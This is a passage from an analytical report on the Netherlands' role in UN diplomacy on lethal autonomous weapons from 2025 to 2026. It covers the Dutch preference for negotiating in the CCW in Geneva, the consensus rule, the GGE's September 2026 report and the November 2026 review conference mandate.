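He circulated the new draft on the first day of the New York consultations, so it could not reflect what delegations said there. Later that month, Human Rights Watch criticised the draft for concentrating on international humanitarian law, applying only to armed conflict and not banning autonomous weapons that target people. Human rights and police use of autonomous weapons had been prominent topics at the consultations. Amnesty International had urged the General Assembly to open treaty negotiations the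 following year.

Twenty-six speakers followed In den Bosch in that session, and he then took the floor again, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). There is no known record of his reply. He also faced criticism at the consultations. Acheson reports that Brazil deplored a "diminishing culture of consensus", in which states treat consensus as a personal veto, and that Egypt asked whether the GGE was chasing a moving target with an outdated mandate. Egypt said the mandate was almost a decade old, which is roughly the age of the group, but the current mandate dates from 2023.

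### The Dutch national interventions

After the general discussion, the meeting moved on to six themes. The Netherlands appears on Reaching Critical Will's speaker list for three of the thematic sessions.

| Session | Day | States that spoke | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 12 May | 9 | Yes |
| Humanitarian | 12 May | 9 | Yes |
| Security | 13 May | 15 | No |
| Technological | 13 May | 8 | Yes |
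| Ethical | 13 May | 10 | No |
| Regional and global conferences | 13 May | 7 | No |

These were probably national statements, because the New York list has separate entries for the chair, unlike the Vienna list. The Dutch speaker is listed only as "Mr.", so he could have been In den Bosch speaking in his national capacity or a colleague.

UNODA's page for the meeting has the chair's briefing but no text from the Netherlands. It also has none from Mexico, Algeria or Ireland, which spoke in more of the thematic sessions than the Netherlands did. The accounts by Acheson, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots quote several governments but do not mention what the Dutch delegate said.

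The Netherlands' choice of sessions is weak evidence of its policy. It had wanted the international debate to focus on how the law applies, and it spoke in the legal session, but its silence on ethics and security could equally have been due to limited time or staff. In 2024 it had also asked states to discuss, in suitable forums, the use of autonomous weapons by police. The New York meeting was such a forum, but it is unclear whether the Dutch delegate raised the subject.

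The list shows that the Netherlands took part in the detailed discussion more than most of its allies. None of the 21 states behind the Australian statement spoke individually in any of the six thematic sessions. The Netherlands and Norway were the only NATO members that did, and Norway spoke once, on security.

In its next resolution on the subject, the UN General Assembly noted the consultations "with appreciation". UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* describes an event that the Kingdom of the Netherlands hosted in New York on 23 October that year, alongside the Assembly's disarmament committee. In den Bosch, speaking as the group's chair, again reported on its work.

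## Why did the Netherlands want the negotiations kept in Geneva, and has that worked?

The Dutch government wanted to negotiate in Geneva because the major military powers are parties to the CCW, and it doubted that a treaty without them would work. In November 2026 those powers were still in the talks and had accepted a common text. But they had not all agreed to negotiate binding rules, which is what the Netherlands wants.

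### The case for the CCW

In April 2023, the foreign and defence ministers gave parliament three reasons for keeping the negotiations in Geneva (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023). All the major military powers belong to the CCW. The ministers thought it very doubtful that a new protocol or treaty could be effective without those countries. They also saw only limited support at the time for negotiating anywhere else.

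The last reason was a judgement about 2023, so it might not hold in later years. The second matters most. A treaty binds only its members, and the states best able to build autonomous weapons would give up the most by joining. Speaking as chair in New York, In den Bosch said that many states, "if not all", were deeply interested in acquiring some of the capabilities these weapons could provide. In the same speech, he favoured slow agreement over a quick result without the major military powers.

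Singapore made much the same argument in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's review conference. According to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that many would consider a binding instrument the gold standard, but that it would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out.

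The treaty banning anti-personnel mines offers some support for this view. The Reuters journalist Olivia Le Poidevin noted in March 2026 that European states had recently withdrawn from it over Russian threats. Russia never joined the treaty, so its neighbours had accepted a rule that did not bind their most likely opponent. However, the treaty still binds its remaining members, while the CCW has not yet produced any specific new obligations on autonomous weapons.

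The Dutch government did not regard REAIM, its own summit on military AI, as an alternative platform for formal consultations or decisions on autonomous weapons. In June 2023 it told parliament that REAIM also covered subjects outside the GGE's mandate, such as data analysis, decision support and reconnaissance.

However, the Netherlands was willing to use the General Assembly for the broader subject of military AI. In a national statement in 2025, In den Bosch recalled the resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had submitted the year before, and proposed a three-day informal exchange of views for 2026. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align the discussions on military AI and autonomous weapons. The division can look artificial in practice, because the same software belongs to the wider debate on military AI when it recommends targets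 to an officer and to the GGE when a weapon uses it to strike by itself.

### Consensus as a veto

Critics accept that the major powers are in the CCW but object that any one of them can block a decision there. On the first day of the preparatory meeting, Panama complained about "the instrumentalization of consensus as a power of a veto", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Brazil said that procedural issues had constrained substantive discussions for several years. Reaching Critical Will reported that the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and that delegations skipped the general debate.

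Some states that defend the CCW as the forum for negotiations want little from it. Russia told the preparatory meeting that the CCW was the best possible platform and that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. In the same speech, it said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. The United States called the CCW the "best and most credible forum". A forum in which it can veto the outcome is attractive to a government that prefers to keep its options open.

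But preferring Geneva is not in itself a sign of obstruction. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate and also cautioned against moving the talks out of the CCW. Brazil thought the CCW offered the best path to meaningful rules, as long as the parties did not postpone them indefinitely.

Defenders of the Dutch approach can also argue that a majority vote does not bind the states that lose it. Russia would not join a treaty that the General Assembly adopted over its opposition. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a majority vote to restrain Russia, but it is weaker against governments that would accept limits among themselves and see value in setting a standard, because the consensus rule prevents them from doing so within the CCW.

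### The pace of the technology, and the states outside

The talks have been slow. Austria told the preparatory meeting that rapid technological advances "leave us no more time to dwell", and that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. In New York the year before, Egypt had questioned whether the group was chasing a moving target. In den Bosch accepted much of this, saying in New York that the GGE had started with "a concern of the future" and was now dealing with a topic of today.

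His answer was to write rules that would not date quickly. When he presented the group's final report in September 2026, he said its characterisation of the weapons was meant to last. This addresses the risk that new technology will make a text obsolete, but not the weapons that armies buy and use while diplomats are still drafting it.

Another objection is that roughly a third of UN member states are not parties to the CCW. The Philippines, which is a party, said in September 2026 that the subject concerned everyone and should not be discussed only among the great military powers.

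The Netherlands has replied that these states should join the CCW. In a working paper for the CCW parties, it called joining the most straightforward way to take full part in the discussion (Netherlands, 2024). In den Bosch also consulted states that had not joined. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting he held for observers in January 2026, where he explained changes to the draft. These states could therefore comment, and most could join if they wished, but they would then be part of the same consensus procedure that many of them distrust.

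Article 8 of the CCW provides a possible route between the GGE and a separate treaty. Under it, a state can propose a conference to negotiate a new protocol (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). If a majority of the parties, at least 65, agree, the conference goes ahead and is open to all states. Panama wanted to explore this option, and Palestine called for such a conference if the review conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate.

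Using Article 8 would address the complaint about membership and stop a single state from blocking the start of negotiations. It would not settle whether the conference could then adopt a protocol over a major power's objections. The Netherlands has not taken a public position on the idea.

### Where the Netherlands stood among other governments

The Netherlands was one of 70 states that backed a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2022. The Dutch ministers date the statement to September and the ICRC dates it to October. October is more likely, because the committee normally begins its session then.

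The Netherlands also sponsored the UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons and did not vote against the 2024 resolution. Both were compatible with Dutch policy because they left the negotiations to other bodies.

Twenty-one states took a harder line in May 2025, when the Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations warned on their behalf that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards". It called the group the best chance of an outcome that all states could accept. Of the seven European countries that had presented the two-tier approach together in 2022, Finland, France, Germany and Sweden joined Australia, while the Netherlands, Norway and Spain did not. The Dutch ministers had given similar reasons in 2023, but the Netherlands has not publicly explained why it did not join.

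The Netherlands stood between two camps. Unlike Russia, it wanted a binding treaty, and it wanted to negotiate it in Geneva, but it did not publicly oppose discussion elsewhere. SIPRI found that the multilateral debate can falsely appear to be a simple choice for or against a treaty, because states rarely mention many of the factors they weigh. Positions like the Dutch one are therefore easy to miss.

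### The report of September 2026

In den Bosch chaired both GGE sessions in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September. At the start of the March session, he told Le Poidevin that the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument would realistically be missed. He also warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere if the November review conference could not agree to start negotiations.

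Meanwhile, support for negotiating on the basis of his draft was growing. Automated Decision Research, a monitoring group linked to the campaign for a treaty, counted 46 states in favour at the end of 2025 and 76 by the last day of the September session (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Seventy of the 76 were among the CCW's 128 parties, so a majority of the parties wanted to move on to negotiations but could not. Many of the states in favour explicitly asked to negotiate in the CCW, which partly bears out the Dutch view that it was the place to do so.

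The group adopted its final report by consensus on the last night. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". The text is not binding, but the Netherlands welcomed it as a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). For the first time, states as far apart as Austria, China, Russia and the United States had accepted a common characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. The American delegate said such an agreement had "long eluded us". The report also affirms that control and human judgement are needed to comply with international law in armed conflict.

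Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, to a text the group had developed over three years. Ireland said the final text had lost references to predictability, reliability and traceability, to ethical perspectives, and to legal reviews of modified weapons.

Two of the losses matter particularly for the Dutch position because both points were part of the ban on unpredictable weapons that the Dutch government had suggested in 2024. The ICRC said that a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons was dropped despite broad support. Norway regretted that the report does not require human authorisation for material changes to a weapon's mission and targets.

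Delegations disagreed about whether the report kept the two-tier approach. France, India and Spain said it did, while Cuba regretted its absence. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that every delegation had made difficult concessions, but that this was "not a loss" because the work would continue.

He recommended that the review conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway then asked for a mandate to negotiate. The United States expected to need a multi-year mandate, with more sessions each year and subgroups for technical and legal issues. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

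The Netherlands made no separate national statement in that debate. In den Bosch ended his presentation by promising the committee's Peruvian chair his full support "as outgoing Chair of the GGE and in my national capacity". That promise did not show which mandate the Dutch government preferred.

### The review conference of November 2026

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the morning of Saturday 21 November. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Netherlands was not among them. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

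Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of what followed. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told each other in the corridors. The proposed task changed as follows:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
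| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

According to Løvold, the majority gave up the commitment to a binding text during the night to win over Russia and the United States. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms were removed. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

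The new mandate is somewhat better than the old one. From 2024 to 2026 the GGE had to formulate elements of an instrument, and states must now elaborate the instrument itself by 2028. They could still make it a binding protocol. But that would also require consensus, and the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions, which the Netherlands regards as half of what a treaty should contain. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty.

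The conference supported the Dutch case by confirming that the major powers would stay in the CCW process, but it did not show that their presence leads to rules that bind them. Eighteen months after In den Bosch had defended slow agreement in New York, everyone agreed, but largely because the text committed them to little. No government has started negotiations elsewhere, so nobody can know whether they would have done better.

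### Would the Netherlands join talks elsewhere?

Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would now have to pursue rules outside the CCW. No Dutch statement from the review conference is known, and the Dutch government has not publicly said whether it would join talks on such rules.

The reasons the Netherlands gave in 2023 do not settle whether it would join negotiations in another forum. If a large group of states opened such negotiations, the ministers could no longer object that support was limited. They could still doubt the value of a treaty without the major powers, and Russia's conduct in November gives no reason to expect that it would join one. But that doubt has not always decided Dutch policy. The Netherlands joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after other governments moved those negotiations out of the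 CCW, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty.
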